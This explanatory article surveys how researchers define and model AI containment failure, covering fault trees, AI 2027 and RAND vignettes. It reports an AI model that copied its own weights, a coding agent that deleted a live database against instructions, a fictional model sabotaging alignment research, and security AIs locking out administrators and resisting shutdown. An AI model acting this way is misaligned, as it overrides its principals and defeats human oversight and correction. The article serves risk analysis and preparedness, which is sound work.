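# Scenarios of AI containment failure: how they are built, compared and used

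## What is AI containment, and what counts as its failure?

AI containment means restricting what an AI system can reach or affect outside the environment its developers set for it. Some measures are physical, such as a list of who may enter a data centre, and others are a line or two of configuration that stops a program from opening a network connection. Computer scientists were already arguing in the 1990s about whether anyone could confine a machine that thought much faster than humans. The problem stopped being hypothetical in 2026, when several OpenAI agents gained access to the internet during a series of cyberattacks.

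The AI containment failures that people fear most have not happened, so researchers, developers and governments write scenarios, which are causal accounts of how an AI system could escape, leak, fall into the wrong hands or serve a harmful purpose. These scenarios are hard to compare because their writers don't all mean the same thing by failure. A stolen model and a runaway model are both containment failures, but they have different causes and mostly need different precautions.

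### What developers contain, and when

The systems in question are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that grew out of the 2023 government summit at Bletchley Park, describes how companies make them. In the first stage, pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections inside a large network whenever the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting connection strengths are the model's weights. For practical purposes the weights are the model, because anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it.

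Post-training then refines the raw model, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. For computer code, the reward can depend on an objective check, such as whether the program works. This check usually requires running the model's code, so the need for containment begins during post-training, long before the product's release. The standard tool is a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with little or no access to the outside world.

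Testing overlaps with training and needs particular care. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary rulebook that companies can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, says evaluators should have access, where appropriate, to the version of a model with the fewest safeguards, to learn the full extent of what it can do. The Code acknowledges that this access can itself put the model's security at risk. The least guarded version is therefore running while the company is still learning what the model can do.

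The company next combines the model with other software to make a system. ChatGPT is a system, and GPT-5 is one of the models that have powered it. A system that can use tools and pursue a goal with little human supervision is an agent. Developers can sell such systems, but they also use them internally. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), reports that frontier developers increasingly use AI internally to oversee other AI, including in safety evaluations, and that human operators may struggle to verify this oversight.

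A company can release a model by keeping the weights on servers it trusts and offering access through a website or a programming interface, or by publishing the weights for anyone to download. Publication permanently ends the containment of the weights. According to the Singapore Consensus, the risks then spread internationally and irreversibly, and users can remove safeguards fairly easily. The EU Code's security duties likewise end when the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them, and they don't apply to a model weaker than one already available for download.

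Developers thus have to confine a running program, limit its connections and authorisations, and guard a file of weights. In training and testing they rely mainly on the sandbox. After testing they rely more on controlling access and permissions, because an agent has to interact with real systems to be useful inside the company or to a customer. Access, as Bengio and colleagues use the word, covers the channels through which a system can affect the world, such as an internet connection, while permissions are its authorisations to take particular actions, such as running code or making a payment. Both can differ greatly between deployments. A system with access to cloud infrastructure has opportunities to create new computing resources or copy weights out, while a customer-service chatbot has neither.

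Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, recommend an established security rule called least privilege, under which a system gets only the permissions its task requires. They also recommend that developers ask whether the system needs a given tool or connection at all, and consider every action that the connection would make possible. Tight restrictions in critical settings reduce the benefit of using AI there, and Bengio and colleagues expect that companies under competitive pressure may be tempted to loosen them.

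### Four ways for containment to fail

A system can act outside its boundary. In one laboratory study that Bengio and colleagues describe, a model had the opportunity to copy what the experimenters had presented as its own code and weights to new servers, and did so. Such a failure depends partly on the system's behaviour and partly on its freedom to act. The behaviour may come from misalignment, a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its developers or users intend. Misalignment need not involve anything like malice. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Stix and colleagues treat malfunctions other than misalignment as a separate cause, which would remain even if the alignment problem were solved. In either case, the containment remedy is to limit the system's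 freedom to act. The EU Code prescribes sandboxes for this purpose, to lower the risk that a model copies out its own weights.

Model weights can be released by mistake, without a misbehaving system or an enemy. For example, an employee might copy the weights to a machine that the company doesn't manage, and from there they become public. A sandbox around the running model wouldn't prevent this, because the running model isn't involved. Better record-keeping would help. The Code asks companies to keep an internal register of every device that stores unreleased weights, and to set up alerts for any copying to unmanaged devices.

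Theft involves an adversary who looks for gaps in that bookkeeping, and it can happen however well aligned the model is. The Code's benchmark for one type of thief is a group roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, starting with good attack infrastructure but no access to the company. The defences are therefore heavier, and include encrypting the weights in storage and in transit, limiting which people and programs can access them, and commissioning mock attacks to test these protections.

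In the remaining case, the weights stay where they are, but a customer with a valid account gets the model to help with a cyberattack. Security analyses by AI companies, which Bengio and colleagues summarise, indicate that malicious actors and state-associated groups already use AI tools in their operations. Encryption and sandboxes don't prevent this kind of misuse. A developer might instead control who gets access and what they do with it, by releasing a model to vetted customers first and filtering its inputs and outputs. It can also run background checks on its own staff, who may be able to tamper with training as well as use the trained model. This counts as a containment failure even though every technical boundary held, because containment also covers what a system can affect, and here the effects reached people the developer meant to protect.

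Real cases can mix the four. A thief presumably wants to use the model, and a person with access may deliberately instruct a system to undermine human control. The EU Code also groups cases differently, defining "insider threats" to include disgruntled employees, infiltrated spies, models that copy themselves out, and accidental leaks. That grouping is reasonable for a security team, which must protect the weights no matter who or what moves them. It is less helpful to someone writing a scenario, because a careless engineer and a misaligned model may cause the same leak in very different ways.

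### Hazard, harm, threat model, scenario

Some ordinary words have narrower meanings in this literature. Bengio and colleagues define a hazard as any event or activity that could cause harm. An agent running commands on a company's live database is a hazard even when nothing goes wrong. Harm is the damage itself, which can range from lost records to injuries and deaths. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The Code adds the term "near miss" for a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't.

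A threat model states who or what could cause harm, by what general route, and to what. A minimal example is "outside criminals, through the company's network, to the weights". Because "threat model" has a specific meaning in cybersecurity, the Code's drafters preferred "risk modelling" for the structured work of specifying the pathways by which a risk might materialise. They acknowledge that many people use the two terms interchangeably.

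A scenario explains how an outcome could come about. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies, looking for scenarios they could compare. They accepted a passage if it contained either a detailed narrative of the events leading to an outcome or an abstract but highly detailed logical argument about how an AI system could cause it. The sentence "an AI escapes and shuts down the power grid" meets neither criterion because it names an outcome without explaining what would lead to it.

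A narrative scenario describes a sequence of events, often with dates and invented company names, while an abstract argument sets out premises. Bengio and colleagues outline an abstract argument by listing three factors that would allow people to lose control of AI: systems have capabilities that could undermine human control, they have a propensity to use those capabilities that way, and people deploy them where they have or can gain the opportunity. Containment acts mainly on the third factor. The outline has too little detail to pass the causal-detail test, but a writer who specified the capabilities, the propensity and the opportunity would have a scenario without needing a narrative.

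Companies that sign the EU Code must develop scenarios for every systemic risk they identify, use them to model the risk, and then estimate its probability and severity. The Code defines a scenario as "a scenario in which a systemic risk stemming from a model might materialise", which is circular and requires no causal detail. Companies have to provide that detail only when they model the risk, where they must specify pathways.

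### What "loss of control" means

Many of the gravest scenarios end in loss of control, but loss of control and containment failure can each happen without the other. If thieves steal a model and run it, containment has failed, yet they may have the model under good control. People could also lose control with every sandbox intact, if society relies on AI so heavily for its decisions that human control erodes. Bengio and colleagues call this case "passive" loss of control and set it aside.

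Even the narrower, active sense has no agreed definition. The EU Code covers cases in which humans can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model. The word "reliably" makes this wording broad, because people arguably cannot reliably direct a system that follows instructions nineteen times out of twenty.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the first edition of the survey, used a much stricter definition. In its scenarios, AI systems operate "outside of anyone's control", and people have "no clear path" to regaining it. Stix and colleagues noticed that this wording left it unclear whether a scenario counts if people could regain control, but only with extreme difficulty and at great expense. The 2026 edition includes such cases by requiring that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible", although its glossary still has the older wording.

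In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report from the research institute RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) define loss of control as situations in which "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The definition does not mention recovery, so a situation could meet it even if people stopped the system an hour later, provided that the consequences were at least potentially catastrophic.

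These definitions can classify the same event differently. In 2025, a coding agent wiped a company's entire live production database despite explicit instructions not to make any changes. Stix and colleagues argue that this counts as loss of control under the EU Code, since the user could not reliably direct the system, but not under the 2025 Safety Report, since regaining control was simple. It does not count under the 2026 wording either. Bengio and colleagues separate present-day cases of AI behaving in unintended ways from loss of control, and discuss them under reliability.

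The table compares the definitions and adds one from a US Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025. The verdicts on the Code and the 2025 report come from Stix and colleagues, and the others follow from the wording of the definitions.

| Definition | What it requires | Does the deleted database count? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | People cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Yes |
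| *International AI Safety Report*, 2025 | Systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it | No |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | Systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible | No |
| Somani and colleagues (RAND) | Oversight fails to constrain an autonomous general-purpose AI, with potentially catastrophic consequences | Doubtful: oversight failed, but the damage was limited |
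| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Any of several conditions, including behaviour contrary to instructions | Yes, on a plain reading |

The "yes" for the EU Code rests on reading one sentence in isolation, as Stix and colleagues do. In the Code, that sentence describes a type of *systemic* risk, which must, among other things, have a significant impact on the EU market. One firm's lost database would hardly qualify. The event fits the wording of the definition but is not necessarily something the Code exists to prevent.

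The example is also relevant to containment, because the only barrier between the agent and the data was an instruction. The agent was evidently able to delete the records. Under a rule of least privilege, an agent that was supposed to change nothing would have been unable to do so. Withholding one permission would probably have prevented the deletion, whether or not it counts as loss of control.

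The definitions also treat stolen weights differently. The Safety Report defines loss of control as a system being "outside of *anyone's* control", so a stolen model that the thieves can control doesn't qualify. The EU Code refers to "humans" losing the ability to direct or shut down a model. It is unclear whether this means the developers, who have lost that ability over the stolen copy, or people in general, who haven't.

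"Loss of control" has no settled definition, partly because different groups arrived at the phrase separately. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies an accident-analysis method from engineering to AI, distinguishes the perspectives of AI safety practitioners, writers on existential risk and engineers who build safety-critical systems. Stix and colleagues looked for a usable definition in older industries but did not find one. In aviation, loss of control can mean that an aircraft departs from its intended flight path. In the nuclear sector, it can mean a chain reaction that ends in an explosion, as at Chernobyl, or the loss of a licensed radioactive source.

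Writers on AI also disagree on substance. Some think loss of control requires a system more intelligent than people, or even a superintelligence, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks a "sufficiently capable machine" is enough. Stix and colleagues worked around this disagreement by counting a scenario as loss of control if any one of four published definitions could reasonably cover it, and 40 scenarios qualified. A study that used the Safety Report's wording alone could well have found fewer.

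Which definition a writer prefers depends largely on their purpose. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, adopts the 2026 wording because it covers only catastrophes, and distinguishes its two cases. If regaining control would be extremely costly, governments need a response plan. If it would be impossible, no response plan will help, and the only useful work is making infrastructure harder to take over beforehand. Gruetzemacher also separates adversarial cases, in which a system works against human control, from accidental ones, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for anyone to step in. "Containment" here means the steps that stop an incident already under way, for example by cutting off data centres, networks or power. This is the usual sense in incident response, and Somani and colleagues use it too. The word also has a preventive sense, which is keeping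 a system within bounds to begin with.

The broad definition is useful to regulators because it includes small failures while they are still easy to study. But Stix and colleagues worry about "crying wolf", because officials may stop taking the phrase "loss of control" seriously if it covers every disobeyed instruction. They worry equally that without a clear definition nobody will recognise the early warnings. The problem is worst in an emergency, when someone has to decide quickly whether an event is serious enough to act on. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, and they call on governments to work with AI developers to establish a shared definition.

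## How have researchers written scenarios of containment failure?

A definition of loss of control specifies which outcomes count, but it doesn't explain how events could lead from a working AI company to one of them. To describe that path, some researchers write one long story with dates and numbers, and some write a short account of a single crisis. Others distrust single stories, so they list the factors that could vary and combine them, or they argue that several routes lead to disaster and that closing one leaves the rest open. A more detailed scenario covers fewer possible futures, and most disagreements about method stem from that trade-off.

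### A long narrative: *AI 2027*

The best-known narrative, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, came out in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. A small group that includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play out a crisis as a game, and on feedback from more than 100 people, including dozens of specialists in AI governance and technical work.

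The authors also published forecasts of computing power, of the pace of AI progress and of the goals that AI systems might acquire. The story is only partly based on these forecasts. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland explained that the computing forecast came early and went more or less straight into the text. For the AI's goals, the group wrote out several hypotheses and used the one they thought most likely. The forecasts of when AI would outdo human programmers, and how fast it would improve after that, came late, when moving the plot by a year would have meant a lot of rewriting, and they mainly explain the authors' reasoning.

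Containment becomes central to the plot in early 2027. OpenBrain's safety team finds that its new model, Agent-2, might be able to copy itself to other servers and survive there if it got out. The tests show only that it has this ability, not whether it would use it. Agent-2 doesn't escape, but in February Chinese intelligence steals its weights with help from an insider. China's leaders have been debating whether to steal the previous model or wait for a better one, because OpenBrain will notice the theft and tighten its security, and they may not get a second chance. A threat model of the form "a state, through an insider, to the weights" would cover this theft but not its timing, which matters a lot to anyone deciding when security has to be ready.

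Between mid-2026 and September 2027, OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent shrinks from about six months to two. OpenBrain's safety team has found signs that a newer model, Agent-4, is sabotaging research that might expose its misalignment. Agent-4 does much of the company's daily work, including its cybersecurity. The safety team wants to suspend it, but others at the company answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is close behind. A joint committee of company and government officials has to decide.

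In the ending the authors wrote first, the committee votes to carry on. Agent-4 designs a successor that shares its goals, companies and governments hand over more and more decisions to AI, and in 2030 the AI systems kill almost everyone. In the other ending, OpenBrain uses its small lead to switch to a safer way of building AI, and the switch works.

The theft shortens the American lead, and the short lead then becomes the argument against stopping to check Agent-4, although the theft didn't make it misaligned. Better security in February would have left more time in September. Readers can easily miss this connection when theft and misbehaving systems are covered under separate headings, and showing such connections is probably the best thing a long narrative can do. The story is also unusual because the dangerous system never breaks out, so a stronger sandbox would have changed little.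 The authors see no reason why Agent-4 would try to leave its data centre when the company keeps giving it more responsibility and will let it design the next model.

Lifland told AXRP that the group spent a while trying to write a happier ending, in which humanity survives even if solving alignment takes longer than two or three months. They couldn't write one they found realistic, because the geopolitics needed to allow that much time seemed too far-fetched. The attempt taught them something that a forecast of dates would not have, though it is direct evidence only of what they found believable and indirect evidence about geopolitics.

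### What the detail costs

A disaster that requires several conditions can't be more likely than the least likely of them. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines a conjunctive model by this property and gives Joseph Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI as an example. A long scenario can therefore be unlikely even when each step is likely. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has a probability of about 11%.

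Readers tend to find a story with names, motives and dates more likely than a bare statement of its outcome, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. Lifland counts the effect as a benefit, since a scenario "feels more pressing or real" than an abstract argument and more people read it to the end. Those are good reasons to write a scenario, but they don't make it more likely to happen.

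Press coverage of *AI 2027* showed this effect. Its authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for the arrival of AI that could do essentially all human intellectual work, but the dates by which they thought it at least 50% likely were later. The AI Futures Project complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, published in January 2026, that the *Guardian*, the *Daily Mirror* and the magazine *Inc.* had all implied that the group was confident of 2027. The group had stressed its uncertainty several times in the text, but had also put the year in the title.

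Lifland defends the method but concedes that such a detailed story is unlikely to come true in full. The authors tried to get the main points right and then filled in details they knew were unlikely. For example, the story gives its AI systems a specific set of goals, and Lifland recalls the group putting the chance of those exact goals at perhaps 10% or 20%. Choosing the most likely event at every step would not have solved the problem, because the story would then be too calm to be realistic. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who always picks the more likely option will never include it, yet the chance of at least one such event in three years is about two in three. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* was probably still too calm.

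Many of the particulars also matter less than they appear to. By 2030 in the race ending, misaligned systems run nearly everything, and the authors think that humanity's fate no longer depends on which weapon the systems use, so a different weapon would not change the argument. Other details do affect the argument, and the main case for concreteness is that it makes them explicit. In the story, OpenBrain's models stop reasoning in written English and start to reason in long strings of numbers that people can't read. The AI Futures Project states that if the first AI systems to automate AI research still reason mostly in honest, readable English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the story "importantly different and more optimistic". A reader who doubts that models will stop reasoning in English can therefore see how the story would change. Critics would find much less to examine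 in a general claim such as "a misaligned AI deceives its developers".

The authors add that concrete predictions let people check years later who was right. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo wrote a shorter scenario, which the group credits with foreseeing chip export controls and training runs costing $100 million. They acknowledge that it got many things wrong. Their list of successful predictions is weak evidence of accuracy because the forecaster's own team compiled it, but nobody could have compiled even that list from a vaguer text.

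This concreteness attracted criticism, some of which the authors accepted. In 2025 a pseudonymous critic, titotal, examined the model behind the dates, which extrapolates the length of the tasks that AI can complete and allows each doubling to come faster than the last. The critic pointed out that a graph the authors had been circulating did not match what their model typically produced. The authors agreed, apologised, and also dropped one of their arguments for ever-faster doubling. They admitted to guessing the highest score that AI could reach on one benchmark, but defended this as better than not fitting a curve at all. The AI Futures Project has since corrected the graph, and in July 2025 it revised the forecast, moving the median date back by a year and a half.

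This exchange weakened the case for the scenario's date more than the case for its plot. Lifland says the story never depended closely on the timeline model, so an error in the model's curve doesn't undermine the sequence of events from a theft to a vote against pausing. If so, the forecasts also gave the plot less support than readers of the appendices might have thought.

Kokotajlo and Lifland kept revising their dates after that. At publication, Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats top human experts at virtually everything, was 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. By January 2026 they had moved these to the end of 2030 and the start of 2035, respectively. The dates then began to move earlier. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

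The largest shift came on November 10, 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless someone deliberately and substantially slows development. By this they mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%. Their main reason was an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They therefore estimated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the story. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a pace by November had been less than 4% under even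 the most aggressive version of their model.

Within nineteen months, the forecasts moved several years later and then most of the way back, while the plot stayed the same. The November update is strong evidence about how quickly the story's events would happen, but not that a theft would lead a committee to vote against pausing. Lifland and colleagues still hold the two beliefs on which the plot rests. They think that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that if a company trains one soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and maybe the weights.

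### Short policy vignettes

A vignette is a simpler kind of scenario that describes one crisis briefly enough for an official to read before a meeting. Nidhi Kalra and Benjamin Boudreaux of RAND wrote several for *Not Just Superintelligence* (2025), and Stix and colleagues summarise two of them in their review.

One scenario begins when American utilities hand much of the control of the electricity grid to increasingly powerful AI systems that turn out to be optimising for the wrong target. The systems impose blackouts to balance the grid. Each round achieves less, so they make the blackouts longer and more frequent. Infrastructure fails and the public panics. People buy batteries, which increases demand, so the systems take control of power generation and limit battery production. By 2028 some systems are blocking human intervention altogether. China accuses the United States of unleashing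 destabilising AI and threatens to intervene. Governments eventually pull AI out of critical infrastructure, but public services deteriorate and unrest grows.

In the other vignette, a cybersecurity AI sharply reduces incidents, and by 2027 organisations in every sector depend on it. In 2028 it starts to pursue "perfect security". It treats slow human decisions as a risk and locks administrators out. When they try to shut it down, it treats the attempt as a threat and tightens its restrictions. Work at hospitals and ports slows drastically. Operators take systems offline, but the AI remains in firmware and backups. Staff shortages and inaccessible records slow the recovery, and the United States has to ask for foreign aid.

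Both cases start with an organisation buying a useful product and giving it too much authority. Neither involves a thief, an escape or a hostile machine. Each gets worse because people respond sensibly, in the first case by buying a battery in a blackout and in the second by trying to switch off a program that has locked everyone out. A policymaker can find the point where a restriction would have helped, which in the second case comes before anyone lets a security product revoke administrators' accounts. This example makes the rule of least privilege much easier to defend.

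Brief scenarios cover difficult steps in only a phrase. The version that Stix and colleagues reproduce leaves out how the security system became so deeply embedded that removing it failed, although the severity of the outcome depends on this. The scale of the lockout is also vague. To put a price on it, Stix and colleagues compared it with Hurricanes Sandy and Maria, estimating what each would have cost if it had hit the whole country. Their estimates varied twentyfold, from $1.28 trillion to $25.4 trillion.

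Vagueness does less harm when people use a short scenario for rehearsal. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) reports on RAND exercises in which participants responded to a "robot insurgency". Participants concluded that a successful response depended on what governments had built before the crisis. They prioritized rapid analysis of AI and cyber incidents, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed response plan. Those conclusions hold even if a robot insurgency is unlikely, because other emergencies would require much the same preparation.

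### Combining factors

A single story doesn't show what would happen if one of its assumptions were different. A writer can explore this by choosing a few factors, giving each more than one value, and looking at every combination.

Before writing any failure stories, O'Connell, Ishan and colleagues distinguished two kinds of system that could cause a catastrophe, in a project at AI Safety Camp, a research programme. They noted that most discussions of catastrophe concern an AI that acts independently of people. They added the human-machine system, in which people and AI consistently work together towards a goal, as in a corporation that maximises shareholder value or a state that seeks global power. The AI might supply superhuman skill at hacking or military strategy, while the people supply the goals and an understanding of how the world works. This kind of failure could come earlier because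 it doesn't require an AI with ambitions of its own.

They then crossed this distinction with another, between one dominant actor and many. The present situation is roughly one of many human-machine systems, none of them dominant. If many autonomous AIs gradually take over instead, the likely failure is a breakdown of the whole system with no single culprit. The classic takeover story involves one autonomous, misaligned AI. A writer who starts from that story is most likely to miss the remaining combination, a single human-machine system that outgrows all its rivals. Nobody outside the organisation can stop such a system, even though the AI may be perfectly obedient and every sandbox intact. O'Connell and colleagues doubt that this would last. They describe a "takeover from within", in which the people in charge rely on the AI more and more until they are figureheads. They also describe a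 separate path for accidents, which need neither misalignment nor loss of control. An example is a cyberattack that does far more damage than the attackers intended.

The map widens the range of stories, but its makers also argue that three of the four combinations are unstable and drift towards the single misaligned AI. They reason that rivals benefit from cooperating only while each has some lasting advantage, and that an AI that keeps improving could acquire any skill its rival had. This claim is much larger than the map can support. It requires intelligence to grow without effective limit and at different speeds in different systems, and if either condition fails, rivals could remain in balance. The claim also weakens the case for the map, because there is less point in telling the paths apart if they all end in the same place. The team calls the map preliminary and very likely incomplete.

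The number of possible combinations limits how well this method works in practice. CFG, a European think tank, followed standard foresight practice when it wrote a set of AI scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025. It first identified 25 parameters that could shape the outcome. Even with only two settings each, 25 parameters produce more than 33 million combinations. Researchers have to discard nearly all of them, and choosing which to keep relies on the same judgement that the method was supposed to constrain.

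### Several routes to the same disaster

In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Kaj Sotala (2018) observed that most discussion followed one script, in which a research group develops AGI, and the AGI becomes superintelligent, escapes from its creators and takes over the world. Critics complained that this was a very specific story with many burdensome details, and Sotala thought they were correct. He responded with combinations of alternative events, to show that at most points in the script something else could happen and still end badly.

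An AI might escape by persuading someone to release it or by exploiting a technical weakness, but its creators might also release it voluntarily. Sotala lists several reasons they might do so: profit or competition, crime or terrorism, ethical conviction, confidence that the system is safe, and desperation, for example when the person in charge is close to death. A perfect sandbox would prevent escapes, but a system could be in control while still confined. For example, it might officially only advise a corporation, but its advice has never been wrong, and no employee will risk their job by going against it.

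The other steps have alternatives too. An AI wouldn't need to be superintelligent if it were capable enough in one dangerous area, such as cyberwarfare or social manipulation. It also wouldn't need to be certain of victory before acting. If several AI systems were competing, one might act early despite a slim chance of success because waiting would reduce that chance further. Such an attempt could fail and still kill millions of people, which is why Sotala includes catastrophes with ten million or more deaths as well as the end of humanity.

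When any one of several events could cause a disaster, the disaster is at least as likely as the most likely of those events. If three independent routes each have a 10% chance of leading to disaster, the chance that at least one does is about 27%. Blocking one route completely lowers that chance only to 19%. This is the strongest reason not to treat a good defence against one scenario as a solution to the problem.

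But the figure of 27% depends on the routes being independent, and Sotala's routes often aren't. Several of them share a cause, an AI whose goals conflict with people's, and solving that problem would make them all less likely. If three 10% routes always occurred together, the total would be only 10%. Each route is also a chain of conditions, so it has the same problem as any other story. A writer can make a list of routes look alarming by adding variants of the same one. The disjunctive argument therefore answers the critics only to the extent that the routes are distinct and each is plausible by itself.

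It also gives little guidance on what to do. In a comment on the same piece, Sotala assumed that countermeasures existed but found it hard to name them, because so much depended on how society and the technology developed. If many corporations ran their daily business on early forms of AGI, regulation might help. "But that's assuming a specific scenario", Sotala added, and even then a regulator would have to get many of its details right.

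## How is a containment failure broken down into causes?

Sotala's routes to catastrophe are alternatives, joined by "or", and each route is a chain of conditions, joined by "and". Engineers have long drawn diagrams of such chains to work out how a reactor or an aircraft could fail, and AI researchers have adopted them. A diagram is easier to check than a story because it shows every "and" and "or". But researchers have to identify the failures before they can draw them, which is hard for a system that nobody fully understands. Some newer methods therefore start with who controls what, or with a list of the things an AI system can do.

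### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree begins with an unwanted outcome, called the top event, and works back to its possible causes. Causes joined by an AND gate must all occur to produce the event above them, while any one is enough at an OR gate. An event tree works forwards from a mishap, such as a reactor losing its coolant, and branches at each safeguard according to whether it worked, so that every path ends in either a safe shutdown or damage.

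*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) explains that analysts often use event trees and fault trees together. The event tree gives the order of events, and a fault tree under each safeguard shows how that safeguard could fail. One event tree in the paper starts with the public release of a model that is very good at phishing and has too few protections. It then branches on whether someone adapts the model for attacks, whether existing defences detect the new method and, if they don't, whether the attackers get into critical infrastructure. The outcomes range from minor disruption to a widespread power failure.

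A bow-tie diagram joins the two trees at a central event, with causes on the left and consequences on the right. In Touzet and colleagues' diagram, the central event is the loss of effective control over a powerful AI agent. The barriers on the left include tests for odd behaviour and limits on computing power, and those on the right include plans for an internationally coordinated shutdown. Containment can go on either side, depending on whether it is meant to prevent an incident or to contain one already under way.

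*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) identifies the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees. The US Atomic Energy Commission had recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, to estimate how likely a major reactor accident was and what its consequences would be. Because a reactor has thousands of safety components, Rasmussen proposed to calculate the probability of each chain of component failures and add up the probabilities. Stephen Hanauer, an adviser to the commission, found the plan persuasive but wondered whether they dared attempt it yet, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

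The fault tree existed before Rasmussen's team used it. By 1971 NASA and aircraft manufacturers had versions that would also work for reactors, according to NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011). Critics attacked the finished study so fiercely that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the new regulator, disowned its executive summary, and interest revived only after a serious reactor accident. NASA, according to its *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), avoided quantified risk analysis because a calculation had given an unacceptably low probability of mission success, and it changed course only after losing the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. The method became standard in both industries only after these disasters.

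### A fault tree for superintelligence

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, applied the technique to AI that is significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. Their model, ASI-PATH, has a global catastrophe as its top event. Six conditions lead to it, and all six must hold:

- Superintelligence is possible through an AI that repeatedly improves itself.
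- People build a "seed AI" that can start this process.
- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
- The AI doesn't make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely.

If the first three conditions hold, a superintelligence gains a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough superiority to dominate the world. If the other three also hold, it uses that advantage to cause a catastrophe. If any one of the six fails, this particular catastrophe can't happen.

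Nobody can do anything about the first of the six conditions, and some of the others may offer little protection. Some writers think that any sufficiently intelligent mind would become cooperative, in which case the fifth condition would never hold. Others think that almost any simple goal, even playing chess well, could be dangerous. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that nobody could deter a superintelligence that had a decisive advantage. If he is right, the sixth condition holds whenever the first three do, so the tree effectively has only five conditions.

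In ASI-PATH, "containment" means anything that stops an AI from gaining a decisive advantage, including limits on self-improvement, other AIs that hold it in check, and technology that enhances human abilities enough for people to keep up. Barrett and Baum use "confinement" for restrictions built into the AI's own hardware or software, which is closer to the usual idea of a sandbox.

The "containment fails" condition has two branches. In the first, the limits on takeoff fail. Takeoff is the progress from seed AI to superintelligence, and it can be "hard", meaning too fast for people to intervene, or "soft". Either kind can happen because the AI gets more hardware, gets better hardware, or writes better software, so the limits can fail in six ways. In the second branch, containment of the superintelligence fails, either because the developers didn't try to contain it or because it escaped.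 Developers might not try because they don't know how, think containment wouldn't work, or want the AI to win.

Barrett and Baum describe the gate that joins these two branches inconsistently. They first write that containment fails if takeoff limits fail *or* if superintelligence containment fails. In the next sentence, they write that the AI gains its advantage if it takes off *and* nobody contains it. Only the second version fits their definition, because an AI that never takes off isn't a superintelligence, and one that takes off but stays contained has no decisive advantage.

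Confusing an AND gate with an OR gate can greatly change the estimated risk. If, for illustration, each of two barriers fails one time in ten and the failures are independent, containment fails 1% of the time with an AND gate and 19% of the time with an OR gate. A reader would be unlikely to notice this mistake in a narrative scenario, but it stands out in a fault tree, which is a good reason to draw one.

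The gate also changes the branch's minimal cut sets. A cut set is a group of basic events that together cause the outcome, and it is minimal if removing any event means the outcome no longer follows. With AND, the containment branch has twelve minimal cut sets, all pairs, because any of the six kinds of takeoff can combine with either of the two containment failures. One example is a rapid improvement in software at a company that has built no containment. With OR, the branch has eight minimal cut sets, each a single event that would be enough on its own. Touzet and colleagues recommend using minimal cut sets to decide which routes to quantify first, since they are the most direct ways for the system to fail.

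Larger sets of failures aren't always safer, because one event can cause several of the failures in a set. A hard takeoff defeats the limits on takeoff and leaves no time for anyone to correct the AI's goals while it is improving. ASI-PATH puts these two failures in different parts of the tree, but treating them as independent would underestimate the chance of both happening.

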